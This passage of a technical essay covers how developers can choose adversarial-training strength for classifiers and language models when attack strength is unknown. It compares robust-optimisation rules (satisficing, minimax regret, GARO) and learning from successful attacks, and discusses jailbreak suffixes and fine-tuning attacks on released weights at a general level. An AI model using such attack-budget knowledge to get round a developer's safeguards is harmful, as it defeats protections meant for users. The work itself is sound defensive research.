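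For fine-tuning attacks, the budgets in published tests cover a fairly narrow range. Tamirisa and colleagues mention 500 steps as an example, the PATCHER experiments used 2,000, and the Booster experiments used 1,000 to 5,000. The number of harmful examples was usually between 50 and 500. These budgets come from experiments, not observed attackers, and are far below the limit that Tamirisa and colleagues set, which is a significant fraction of the original pre-training compute. Even within this narrow range, Booster's harmful score rose steeply as attacks got longer.

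A prior on such a scale is easier to state in factors than in steps. Suppose a developer expects a median of 500 steps, with the logarithm of steps normally distributed and one standard deviation equal to a factor of 4. The 90th percentile is then about 3,000 steps. With the same median and a factor of 10, it is about 9,600. The quantile rule gives the same answer whether losses are linear in steps or in the logarithm of steps, as long as both losses use the same scale. This is because the 90th percentile is the same attack on either scale.

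### Learning from successful attacks

A developer can retrain after each successful attack instead of forecasting how strong attacks will be. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what a learner can guarantee without knowing in advance which perturbations are possible. The attacker in their model knows the current classifier and may use any perturbation in the unknown set. After each successful attack, the learner sees the perturbed input and its true label, and updates the classifier. The aim is to limit the total number of successful attacks.

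A small example shows why the number of successful attacks can have a limit. Suppose the correct rule is one of 1,024 possible cut-offs on a scale, with safe inputs below it and harmful ones above. The learner classifies each input by a majority vote of the cut-offs that are still possible. If an attack succeeds, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the remaining cut-offs are ruled out. After ten successful attacks, only the correct cut-off is left, and no further attack can succeed, however ingenious the attacker is.

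In general, the limit is the Littlestone dimension of the set of classifiers the learner may choose from. This is the largest number of mistakes that someone choosing the examples can force the best possible learner to make. For the cut-offs, it is 10. Montasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound. In this example, for some data and perturbations, an attacker can succeed about five times against any learner, even one that knows the exact distribution of unattacked inputs. For most other sets of classifiers, the proven lower bound is far below the upper bound, and the true number is unknown.

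Unlike the guarantees from robust optimisation, this one still holds when the attacker adapts, but it requires that some classifier in the set withstand every allowed perturbation. When one of these perturbations changes the evidence for the right answer, as in the stripes example of Zhang and colleagues, no such classifier exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

For language models, the limit is also too high to be useful. The halving argument shows that the number of mistakes can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify a classifier, which is 112 billion for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. The true figure is surely lower, but nobody has a method for calculating it. Montasser and colleagues also say their algorithms may not be easy to implement at this stage.

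### Attack oracles before release

A developer who wants to finish learning before release needs a substitute for real attackers. Montasser and colleagues call the ideal substitute a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that takes any classifier and any example and either returns a perturbation that works or confirms that none exists. Their simplest algorithm queries the oracle on each training example in turn and updates the classifier whenever the oracle finds a successful perturbation. It stops after a full pass in which the oracle finds none. The algorithm makes at most about as many queries as the number of training examples times the Littlestone dimension, which is about 2,000 for 200 examples and the cut-offs above. Given enough examples, the resulting classifier is also robust on new data.

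No perfect oracle exists for neural networks. The search that Mądry and colleagues used for images can miss perturbations that work, and suffix searches on language models miss many more. A developer with an imperfect attacker can still keep each classifier until an attack succeeds, and release the first one that withstands a set number of attacks in a row. In the cut-off example, the learner goes through at most 11 classifiers. If the required number is 537, the chance of releasing a classifier that this attacker would beat more than 1% of the time is below 5%, and the whole process takes fewer than 6,000 attacks.

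That guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and only if that attacker doesn't learn or change. Montasser and colleagues point out that a stronger attacker could have a much higher success rate against the same classifier. This is the same strength mismatch as before, except that the developer has chosen an attack procedure instead of a radius.

### When only the radius is unknown

Developers often know something about the attacks they will face. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner) studies cases where the true perturbation set is unknown but belongs to a known family, such as balls of different radii in one norm. These balls are ordered, since each contains the smaller ones.

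If some classifier makes no errors at the true radius, the developer can learn a robust classifier from ordinary training data without seeing any attacks. The developer finds the largest radius at which a classifier can still be perfectly robust on the training data, and trains there. This radius is at least as large as the true one, since perfect robustness is possible at the true radius, and a classifier that withstands attacks within a larger radius also withstands those within a smaller one. With 1,024 candidate radii, a search that halves the range each time needs about ten training runs. But the amount of data required may grow exponentially with the complexity of the classifiers.

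This amounts to a recommendation to train at the highest strength that adds no error. Lechner and colleagues prove that when robustness does add error, learning from data alone is impossible in general, even when the family is ordered. In the seventeen-feature example, different radii require different classifiers, and unattacked inputs contain no information about which radius an attacker will use. A perfect attack oracle for the true perturbations makes learning possible, because the developer can use it to test whether a candidate radius is large enough.

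The problem is harder when there are several kinds of perturbation. With two ordered families, such as balls in two different norms, data alone may not be enough even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. An oracle solves this for any finite number of families, but Lechner and colleagues construct a case where no finite number of queries is enough. Two classes lie 6 units apart on a line, and the attacker can move one class by a and the other by b, where a + b = 6. Only one cut-off withstands both moves, and queries can narrow down its position but never determine it exactly.

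They show that abstention helps in such cases. The developer trains one classifier for each family, answers only when all of them agree, and abstains otherwise. Abstaining counts as correct on a perturbed input and as an error on an unperturbed one, much as a language model should refuse jailbreaks but not harmless requests. In the two-class example, one classifier can be trained for moves of the first class and the other for moves of the second, and the combination succeeds without an oracle. A language-model developer could apply the same idea to suffixes and rewritten requests, but the system would refuse any request on which the separately trained models disagree.

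### Hosted and released models

Learning from attacks requires the developer to notice a successful attack, find the right answer and replace the model. According to Montasser and colleagues, this is possible for models that run in the cloud and devices that accept updates. Robust optimisation has a similar distinction between "here and now" decisions, which the planner fixes in advance, and "wait and see" decisions, which can depend on what happens later. Being able to wait never makes the guaranteed result worse. A company that hosts its model can treat the training strength as partly a "wait and see" decision, so it can start below the 90th percentile of its prior and raise the strength when stronger attacks appear.

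How much waiting helps depends on what the company can observe in the meantime. In a numerical example by Gorissen and colleagues, postponing two decisions until one uncertain quantity was known improved the guaranteed result from 29 to 31, but postponing them until a different quantity was known did not improve it. A company's logs show attacks made through prompts and through its own fine-tuning service, but not attacks on downloaded weights.

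In the theory, each successful attack also counts as one mistake, because the learner updates immediately, whereas a real company takes time to respond. If ten attacks succeed over a year, and people use each one 200 times a day for three days before a new version blocks it, the model gives 6,000 harmful answers. A mistake bound therefore has to be multiplied by the delay and by the number of people who share the attack. Even a bound of one mistake is too high when a single harmful answer could do irreversible damage.

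For released weights there is no bound. Attackers can test a private copy as often as they like, and the developer doesn't learn whether an attack succeeded or how. Releasing a corrected version doesn't remove the old one, so a working attack continues to work on every existing copy. The developer can choose the strength only once, and that choice has to hold for as long as people find the model worth attacking. If attackers' fine-tuning budgets doubled every year, the 90th percentile would grow from 3,000 steps at release to 24,000 three years later.

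A developer who plans to release a model's weights can host the model first and use the attacks observed to choose the perturbation strength for training the released version. This should improve the estimate for attacks through the prompt. To learn about attacks on the weights, the developer would have to give the weights to outside testers under controlled conditions, and would learn only what those testers can do.

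## Making one decision that holds up across all strengths

A developer who can't forecast attack strength can look for a model that does reasonably well at every strength in a range. Robust optimisation has several rules for this kind of choice. They start from a forecast p₀ and a family of uncertainty sets, where the set of size γ contains every case p within a distance γ of the forecast. If f(x, p) is the cost of decision x in case p, the worst-case cost of x at size γ, and the lowest worst-case cost that any decision can achieve, are

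$$v(x,\gamma)=\max_{d(p_0,p)\le\gamma} f(x,p)\qquad\qquad v^*(\gamma)=\min_x v(x,\gamma)$$

In robust training, x is the model, the forecast is that nobody attacks, and γ is the attack strength.

A small example shows how the rules differ. A driver has to pick a route before knowing the traffic. Each junction can delay the driver by at most γ minutes, where γ is somewhere between 0 and 4. Without delays, route A takes 20 minutes and has six junctions, route B takes 24 and has three, and route C takes 30 and has one.

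| Longest possible time | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20 | 26 | 32 | 44 |
| Route B | 24 | 27 | 30 | 36 |
| Route C | 30 | 31 | 32 | 34 |

Route A is best while γ is below 1⅓, route B from there to 3, and route C above 3.

### Planning for the largest size

The most cautious rule minimises the worst-case loss at the largest size. Under this rule, the driver takes route C and never needs more than 34 minutes, but takes 10 minutes longer than necessary on a day without traffic.

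This rule depends on a sensible upper limit on attack strength. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) discusses "wild" predictions, which are usually accurate but can be wrong by a very large amount. A set big enough to cover every possible error gives a guarantee too weak to be useful, while a smaller set gives a better guarantee that holds only for cases inside it. A developer faces the same problem with Tamirisa and colleagues' very high limit on fine-tuning attacks. Few models would remain useful after training against an attack that large, and training against a smaller one gives no guarantee against stronger attacks.

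### Letting performance decline at a controlled rate

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, describe a rule for requirements that a planner would rather not break but can break slightly. The planner chooses a normal range Z, inside which the decision must meet the requirement in full. Outside it, the violation may grow no faster than the distance from the range:

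$$\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x,p),K\big)\ \le\ \alpha\cdot\mathrm{dist}(p,Z)$$

K is the set of acceptable outcomes, and α is the largest violation allowed per unit of distance. This is called globalised robustness.

Suppose the driver wants to arrive within 28 minutes when delays are at most 1 minute per junction, and accepts α extra minutes of travel for each further minute of delay per junction. Route C fails the 28-minute requirement. Route A takes 44 minutes at γ = 4, which is 16 minutes over the limit for 3 further minutes of delay per junction, so it needs an α of 16/3, or about 5.3. Route B needs an α of only 2.7, so the driver takes it.

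Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues, in *Globalized robust optimization for nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, extended the rule to nonlinear requirements. A requirement must hold throughout the normal range and may be violated by a limited amount in a larger set around it. For a language model, the developer could require an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and let that limit rise by one percentage point for every further 10 tokens. The developer still has to choose the normal range, but choosing it badly matters less because the rule also limits the ASR outside it.

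### Fixing an acceptable cost

Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, do without a normal range. The planner names an acceptable cost f₀ and looks for the decision whose cost rises above it most slowly:

$$\min_{x,\ \alpha\ge 0}\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,p)\le f_0+\alpha\,d(p_0,p)\quad\text{for all }p$$

The loss exceeds the target by at most α times the forecast's error, d(p₀, p). If the forecast is right, this distance is zero and the decision meets the target.

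With a target of 25 minutes, the driver can't use route C. Route A needs an α of (44 − 25)/4 = 4.75 and route B needs (36 − 25)/4 = 2.75, so the driver takes route B. A target of 22 minutes leaves only route A, and a target of 30 makes route C best. The driver has to decide how many minutes to give up for protection instead of guessing the traffic.

The rule also has no solution if the worst-case loss grows faster than linearly with the distance and the distance has no upper limit, because no α is large enough in that case.

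### Averaging over all sizes

Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty*, minimise a weighted average of the worst-case cost over all sizes:

$$\min_x\ \int w(\gamma)\,v(x,\gamma)\,d\gamma$$

The weights w(γ) have the same role as the sampling distribution in random-radius training. With equal weights from 0 to 4, the average times are 32 minutes for route A, 30 for B and 32 for C. These equal the times at γ = 2 because each route's time changes linearly with γ. Chassein and Goerigk prove that the same holds for ellipsoidal sets and costs that are linear in the uncertain data, so solving one ordinary robust problem at the weighted average size gives the compromise.

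They also point out that if every cost can rise by the same percentage, the decision that is best under the forecast is best at every size. The seventeen-feature classifier under an ℓ2 attack had the same property, for a different reason.

A planner can also keep several decisions and choose between them later. Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, look for the smallest set of decisions that includes a best one for every size of uncertainty. In the driving example, that set contains all three routes. If every road in a network with N junctions can be delayed by the same amount, N routes are always enough, but many more may be needed when the possible delays differ between roads. A company could similarly keep several versions of its model and switch between them, but only while it hosts the model itself.

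### How ordinary regret can reduce protection

Another family of rules compares each decision with what the planner could have done with better information. Ordinary regret is the difference between a decision's cost and the lowest cost that was possible in the case that occurred:

$$R(x,p)=f(x,p)-\min_{x'}f(x',p)$$

Minimax regret means choosing the decision whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to planning for the worst case, but it can favour decisions that do badly in bad cases.

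Suppose plan A has a loss of 10 if the forecast is right, 20 in the worst case and 10 in the best case. Plan B has losses of 11, 22 and 2 in the same three cases. Plan A's largest regret is 8, because plan B's loss is 8 lower in the best case. Plan B's largest regret is 2, in the worst case. Minimax regret therefore selects plan B, even though its loss is higher than plan A's both when the forecast is right and in the worst case.

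Kurtz and van Parys show the same effect in the problem of where to place a delivery hub. The company wants to minimize the average squared distance from the hub to its customers, but has only a forecast of where they will be. The uncertainty set contains every distribution of customers close enough to the forecast, measured by how far customers would have to move on average to turn one into the other.

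When the distribution of customers is known, the best hub is at their average location. A hub at distance D from that point has a regret of exactly D², because the customers' spread adds the same amount to every hub's cost and cancels out. The minimax-regret hub is therefore at the centre of all the average locations allowed by the set of possible distributions. This location does not account for the far-away customers who raise the worst-case cost.

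In their example, the minimax-regret hub has a higher worst-case cost than the hub based on the forecast alone, at every size of the uncertainty set, including zero. A company would therefore be better protected against the worst case if it ignored the uncertainty. If customers could be anywhere, the two hubs would coincide, so minimax regret would add no protection.

The seventeen-feature classifier shows why ordinary regret is a poor measure for attacks. At an attack strength of 0.5, someone who knew in advance that the weak features would be reversed could give them negative weights and reach 82.7% accuracy. Ordinary regret compares every classifier with that figure, but a real attacker would respond by shifting those features the other way, so no classifier can get more than 69.1% against an attacker who sees it first.

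### Adversarial regret

Kurtz and van Parys replace this comparison with one that leaves the attacker free to respond. Their adversarial regret is the difference between a decision's worst-case cost at size γ and the lowest worst-case cost at that size:

$$A(x,\gamma)=v(x,\gamma)-v^*(\gamma)$$

The oracle, the planner used for comparison, knows γ but not which case inside the set will occur. In robust training, the oracle is a developer who knows how strong the attack will be but not which perturbation the attacker will use. Adversarial regret is therefore only the loss caused by training for the wrong strength.

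Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (GARO) limits this regret at all sizes together:

$$\min_{x,\ \alpha\ge0}\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(x,\gamma)\le\alpha\,\varphi(\gamma)\quad\text{for every }\gamma\text{ in the range}$$

The rate function φ sets how much regret is acceptable at each size. Two choices are standard:

- With φ(γ) = 1, the decision's worst-case cost is never more than α above the oracle's. This is the absolute guarantee.
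- With φ(γ) = v*(γ), the worst-case cost is never more than 1 + α times the oracle's. This is the relative guarantee.

Route A's adversarial regret is zero without traffic and 10 minutes at γ = 4, and route C's is the reverse. Route B's is 4 minutes at one of these extremes and 2 minutes at the other, and it never exceeds 4 minutes in between. GARO therefore selects route B, with an absolute α of 4 minutes or a relative α of 20%.

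In the hub problem, the absolute version places the hub where neither the robust rule nor minimax regret would place it at any size, and its largest adversarial regret is about 0.046. Kurtz and van Parys write that this hub's regret is lower than every other hub's at every size. That can't be literally true, because the forecast hub has zero regret at size 0 and the robust hub has zero regret from size 0.25 upwards. The GARO hub does have the smallest maximum regret.

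GARO doesn't guarantee a small α. A large α means that no single decision stays close to the oracle across the whole range, which would give a developer reason to narrow the range or keep control of the model after deployment.

GARO can also be combined with a prior over attack strength. If the strength is at most γ with 90% probability under the prior, then the loss is at most v*(γ) + αφ(γ) with at least 90% probability. The same decision has such a bound at every probability level, whereas a robust decision made for the 90% level has no guarantee in the remaining 10% of cases.

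Finding the GARO decision takes more work than solving one robust problem, because the planner needs v*(γ) for every size. If the worst-case cost is a straight line in γ, and φ is constant or equal to v*(γ), the planner only needs to check the smallest and largest sizes, as with the routes. Otherwise the planner can check a grid of sizes. Another algorithm starts with a few sizes, finds the best decision for those, adds the size at which that decision most exceeds its limit, and repeats.

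### Lepskii's factor of two

The relative guarantee generalises a method that the statistician Oleg Lepskii published in 1993 for estimating a quantity from data of unknown quality. Suppose the data could have low, medium or high noise, and a statistician has an estimate for each possibility:

| Assumed noise | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 ± 1 | 9 to 11 |
| Medium | 15 ± 2 | 13 to 17 |
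| High | 16 ± 4 | 12 to 20 |

Each range is reliable if the noise is at the assumed level or lower. If the noise were low, all three ranges would contain the true value, but the low-noise range doesn't overlap the medium-noise range, so the noise can't be low. The medium-noise and high-noise ranges do overlap, so the statistician picks a value in both, such as 15.

If the noise is actually high, the chosen value and the true value both lie within 4 of the high-noise estimate, so they are at most 8 apart. In general, the error is at most twice the margin that a statistician who knew the noise level could guarantee. Kurtz and van Parys prove that GARO gives the same bound, with α at most 1, when the cost is the distance from the true value and the ranges are reliable.

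Lepskii's method works because the data contain evidence about the noise. Before an attack, a developer's data contain no comparable evidence about attack strength, so the bound of two doesn't apply here. GARO can still find the smallest possible α for a robust-training problem, but that α may be greater than 1.

### The knapsack experiments

Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on a purchasing problem called the minimum knapsack. The planner buys up to 100 units of each of 50 items to reach a required total weight, aiming to spend as little as possible when prices are uncertain. For each type of price data, they combined five versions of the problem with five data sets of 5,000 price lists. They used 80% of the lists for planning and the rest for testing. The largest uncertainty set contained 99% of the planning data.

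Ordinary robust optimisation did best with very small sets. Once the set's size parameter exceeded about 17% of its largest value, the average and worst costs in the test data both rose. The sets that worked well contained none of the price lists in the planning data. The squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations, averages 50 for 50 independent, normally distributed prices, but these sets reached only to about 13. The formal guarantee therefore covered none of the test cases, even though the plans were good.

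GARO used the rate function (1 + γ)^q, with q between 0 and 2. With q at 0.5 or more, it gave a better combination of average and worst cost than the other methods on normally distributed prices. Its guarantees were also tighter across almost the whole range of the test data. It took about 6 seconds per problem, while the others took about 1 second or less.

The results were less clear when a few prices were extremely high. When q was 1 or more, GARO had nearly the best average cost but a higher worst cost than most other methods. When q was 0, it had nearly the best worst cost. The planner therefore still has to choose q, and the choice noticeably affects the results.

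GARO did better than a fixed size in these tests, but the prices were random and came from the same distribution as the planning data. No attacker responded to the plan, and the planning data gave a good estimate of the largest size. The tests also didn't use neural networks.

### Whether a target is a radius in disguise

Kurtz and van Parys also prove a theorem that weakens the case for satisficing. It shows that at least one best satisficing decision is also the ordinary robust decision for some size γ. The main conditions are that the sets of decisions and cases are convex, closed and bounded, and that the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain data. If the cost is strictly concave in the data, the result holds for every best satisficing decision. In the hub problem, a target 4% above the forecast cost gives the same hub as a robust plan of size 0.1.

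Choosing a target indirectly chooses a radius, because the satisficing decision's worst-case cost equals the limit f₀ + αγ at some size γ′. If another decision had a lower worst-case cost at γ′, the planner could reduce α by moving slightly towards it. The satisficing decision already minimizes α, so it must also have the lowest worst-case cost at γ′.

One answer from defenders of satisficing is that people can judge a target more easily than a radius. A developer may not know whether a latent ε of 2 is reasonable but can decide whether losing two points on a test of general knowledge is acceptable. Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, set the target relative to the cost the planner would expect by trusting the prediction, so choosing a target amounts to choosing how much extra cost to accept. Bertsimas, Na and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling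 in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization*, describe a planner who starts with a target and looks for the largest uncertainty set over which it can still be met.

Defenders of satisficing can also point to experiments. In *Robust Conic Satisficing*, Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021) cite some on well-known data sets in which satisficing generally beat robust optimisation, although the researchers had tuned both the target and the radius by cross-validation. Long and colleagues report that satisficing also did better on new data in portfolio and stock-planning problems. Where the theorem applies, some radius would have given an equally good decision, so the advantage probably comes from which values the researchers tried. Evenly spaced targets may cover the useful decisions better than evenly spaced radii.

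A satisficing decision also comes with a bound on its loss at every distance from the forecast. This bound is more informative than a robust decision's guarantee, which covers only distances up to γ′, even when the two decisions are identical.

The theorem can fail without convexity. In a counterexample by Kurtz and van Parys, three decisions have worst-case costs of 2γ, 1 + γ and about 0.5 + 1.77γ. With a target of 0.5, satisficing selects the third, because the second misses the target even at γ = 0 and the first's cost rises faster than the third's. Yet the third doesn't have the lowest worst-case cost at any γ. Neural-network training isn't convex, so a satisficing objective could produce a model that no single training strength would.

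### The rules applied to the seventeen-feature classifier

The classifier with one strong and sixteen weak features is simple enough to calculate what each rule recommends. Suppose the attack strength could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the cost is the error rate. The highest accuracy that a developer who knew the attack strength ε could reach is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+16\,\max(0.3-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}\right)$$

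This is 94.1% without an attack and 69.1% at 0.5. The last two columns of the table show how far each choice falls short of these figures.

| Rule | Training strength | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack at 0.5 | Loss, no attack | Loss, attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore attacks | 0 | 94.1% | 38.4% | 0 | 30.7 |
| GARO, relative | 0.220 | 91.6% | 56.3% | 2.5 | 12.8 |
| Satisficing, 90% target | 0.249 | 90.0% | 60.7% | 4.1 | 8.5 |
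| Globalised, 85% up to 0.1 | 0.264 | 88.7% | 63.2% | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| GARO, absolute | 0.266 | 88.5% | 63.5% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Compromise, equal weights | 0.274 | 87.7% | 64.9% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Plan for the largest | 0.3 or more | 84.1% | 69.1% | 10.0 | 0 |

Absolute GARO chooses the training strength that makes the regret without an attack equal to the regret at attack strength 0.5. That training strength is 0.266, which gives each weak feature 0.046 times the weight of the strong one. The margin is then 1.202 without an attack and 0.346 at 0.5, which gives the accuracies in the table. Any lower training strength increases the regret at 0.5, and any higher one increases the regret without an attack. Regret is smaller at intermediate attack strengths.

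Relative GARO selects a lower training strength because it compares error rates as ratios. The lowest possible error rate is only 5.9% without an attack, so a small increase is large in relative terms. At an attack strength of 0.5, the lowest possible rate is 30.9%. Training at 0.220 gives about 42% more errors than the oracle at both ends of the attack range. Switching to the relative rate function more than doubles the loss under the strongest attack.

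With satisficing, the recommended training strength depends heavily on the target. Requiring 94% accuracy without an attack leads to a training strength of 0.07, which gives 41.8% accuracy against attacks of strength 0.5. Lowering the requirement to 92% raises the training strength to 0.21 and the accuracy against those attacks to 55.0%. A developer using this rule should calculate the results for several targets before choosing one.

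The top of the range matters less than it did for the quantile rule. If attacks could reach 0.8 instead of 0.5, absolute GARO would raise the training strength only from 0.266 to 0.283, and the largest loss would grow from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The range matters less partly because raising the training strength above 0.3 has no further effect on this classifier. In a language model, usefulness could keep falling as the training strength rises.

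The share of inputs that are attacked matters more. The figures above are for the case where every input is attacked at the same strength. If the developer measures overall accuracy and expects only one input in five to be attacked, absolute GARO gives a training strength of about 0.13. Overall accuracy is then within half a point of the best possible at every attack strength from 0 to 0.5.

### Using the rules with neural networks

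A developer can apply the same comparison to measured robustness curves, such as those of Balaji and colleagues' two ImageNet networks, one trained at a fixed radius and the other at a separate radius for each image. Taking the better of the two at each attack strength up to 16/255 as the reference gives these results:

| Measure | Fixed radius | Radius per image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of accuracy, in points | 11.7 | 13.1 |
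| Largest ratio of error rates | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| Average accuracy | 46.3% | 48.3% |

The absolute rule slightly favours the fixed radius, while the relative rule and the average favour the per-image radii. If attacks could only reach 12/255, the per-image network would be the clear choice because its largest loss would drop to 4.8 points. For real networks, the developer's choice of rule and range of attack strengths can therefore decide which model looks best.

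These figures also understate the regret, because they use only two networks as references. Regret at each strength should be measured against the best model that anyone could train for that strength. Finding that model exactly isn't possible for a neural network, so the developer has to train models at several strengths and, at each strength, use the best result that any of them achieves. The model trained at a given strength may not be the best one there, as Gowal and colleagues' tests with larger training radii suggest. Training seven or eight reference models is practical only if the inner search takes little compute, as in continuous adversarial training.

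An inexact inner search overstates accuracy under attack. Regret is the difference between two models' accuracies under attack, so measured regret can be too high or too low. If a longer search would lower the reference model's accuracy by 4 points and the candidate's by 8, the measured regret is 4 points too low. Using the same search for both models doesn't remove the error, because one may be harder to search than the other.

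Small test sets add random error. With 40 harmful requests, the number in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, an ASR of 15% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, which is as large as the regret of the GARO classifier above. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 320 requests at each attack strength. GARO also uses the largest measured regret over all strengths, which chance is likely to have inflated.

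For language models, the hardest problem may be that GARO needs a single measure of how badly a model performs. Image classifiers have one, because a wrong label counts the same with or without an attack. A language model can fail by giving harmful answers under attack, or by refusing too much or losing ability when there is no attack. If the developer measures only ASR, the best reference at every strength is a model that refuses everything. The developer therefore has to decide how many wrongly refused requests are as bad as one harmful answer, which is the same judgement that the quantile rule required. Satisficing largely avoids this, because the developer can set a limit on lost usefulness and minimise the rise in ASR within it. Setting the limit is still a value judgement, but one that is easier to discuss.

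Because training is non-convex, a developer also can't count on finding the GARO model, even with perfect measurements. They could use multi-strength training to imitate the algorithm that adds sizes one at a time, measuring the regret at each of a few strengths and sampling the strength with the largest regret more often. The convergence proof by Kurtz and van Parys wouldn't cover this, because their algorithm needs an exact solution in every round.

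GARO also assumes that attacks can be ordered by a single number, such as a radius in one norm or a limit on fine-tuning steps. This fails when fine-tuning attacks also differ in other settings, such as learning rate and dataset. The developer could calculate the regret for every combination of settings, but five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own reference. Testing a few representative combinations is more practical, but the guarantee then covers only those.
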